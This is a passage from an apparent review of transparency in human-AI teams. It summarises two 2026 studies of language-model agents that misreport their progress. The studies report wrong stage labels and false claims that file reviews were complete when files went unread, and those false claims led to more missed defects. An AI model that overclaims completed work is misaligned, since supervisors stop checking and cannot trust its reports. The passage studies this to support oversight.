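None of the experiments gave people the same information about a learned system at different times and compared the results, so the question remains open. For now, it makes sense to divide the information by how quickly it changes. The system's purpose and known weaknesses can go in a briefing, repeated after each significant update. A sudden loss of confidence or a change of plan has to appear on the display. Barber, a scientist at the company SoarTech, and co-authors take a roughly similar approach in their guidelines, which spread transparency across all three periods and use defence against small drones as an example.

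Reviews after the event depend on an accurate record of what the system did. With agents built on language models, the easiest record to read is the agent's own report, but that report can be wrong.

### Reports that don't match the work

The announcements in Overcooked came straight from the part of the software that controlled the agent. A language model writes its progress report the same way it writes everything else, so nothing guarantees the report matches what the model has done.

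Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested reports that language models made in the middle of a task. The models dealt with simulated customers of a phone company and had to end each message with one of four labels for the stage they had reached: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers worked out the correct label from the state of the simulation, without looking at the model's answer.

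Of the 11 models that did the full set of tasks, four usually left the label out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87 percent of the time before they acted and after they had finished, but no more than 12 percent in between. Most of their mistakes named a stage they had already passed. After the researchers removed some stray formatting, the newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48 percent of the time at the end, when it kept reporting finished work as unfinished. A supervisor who learns to correct for one model's errors therefore can't apply the same correction to the next.

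The reports could also change even when the task did not. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6 to 64 percent. Some of these models may have meant that their own part was over, which is fair to report, but a supervisor who saw only "completed" would think the whole job was done.

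Falsely reporting that work is complete is usually worse than being slow to report it, because people stop checking. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make such false reports by comparing their final reports with the automatic record of their actions. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, in tasks such as looking for security flaws in a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for every model to take in, and the researchers asked each agent to describe how it did the review.

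The test for reading a file was very lenient. If a single line found only in that file appeared in anything the agent opened or searched, the file counted. Even so, the agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 percent. Their final reports on those 774 runs fell into three groups:

- 409 stated that the review was complete;
- 213 didn't mention the gap;
- 152 disclosed it.

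Eighty percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, as were more than half of all reports. The share of misleading reports on incomplete reviews ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models were no better.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to test whether gaps in the agents' reviews mattered. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but anyone who read their reports would have known to keep looking.

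The researchers also had agents hand parts of the review to other agents, which helped them get through more of the files. But when the agents still left files out, at least 83 percent of each model's reports were misleading.

The agents need not have intended to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, whether or not the work is complete, but they didn't test this. Their rates shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work, because they used only five tasks and made them demanding, as simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also used a language model to sort the reports into categories, though the counts of unread files came directly from the record.

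That record would make a better status display than the agent's report. A program could count the files an agent had opened and show "23 of 40" without relying on the agent, much as a valve's position sensor does not depend on the command sent to the valve. The supervisor would then know about the 17 unread files whatever the agent wrote. A count of "40 of 40" would be less informative. In 18 percent of the runs in which agents touched every file, they covered less than half of the lines, and an agent can read a line without noticing what is wrong with it.
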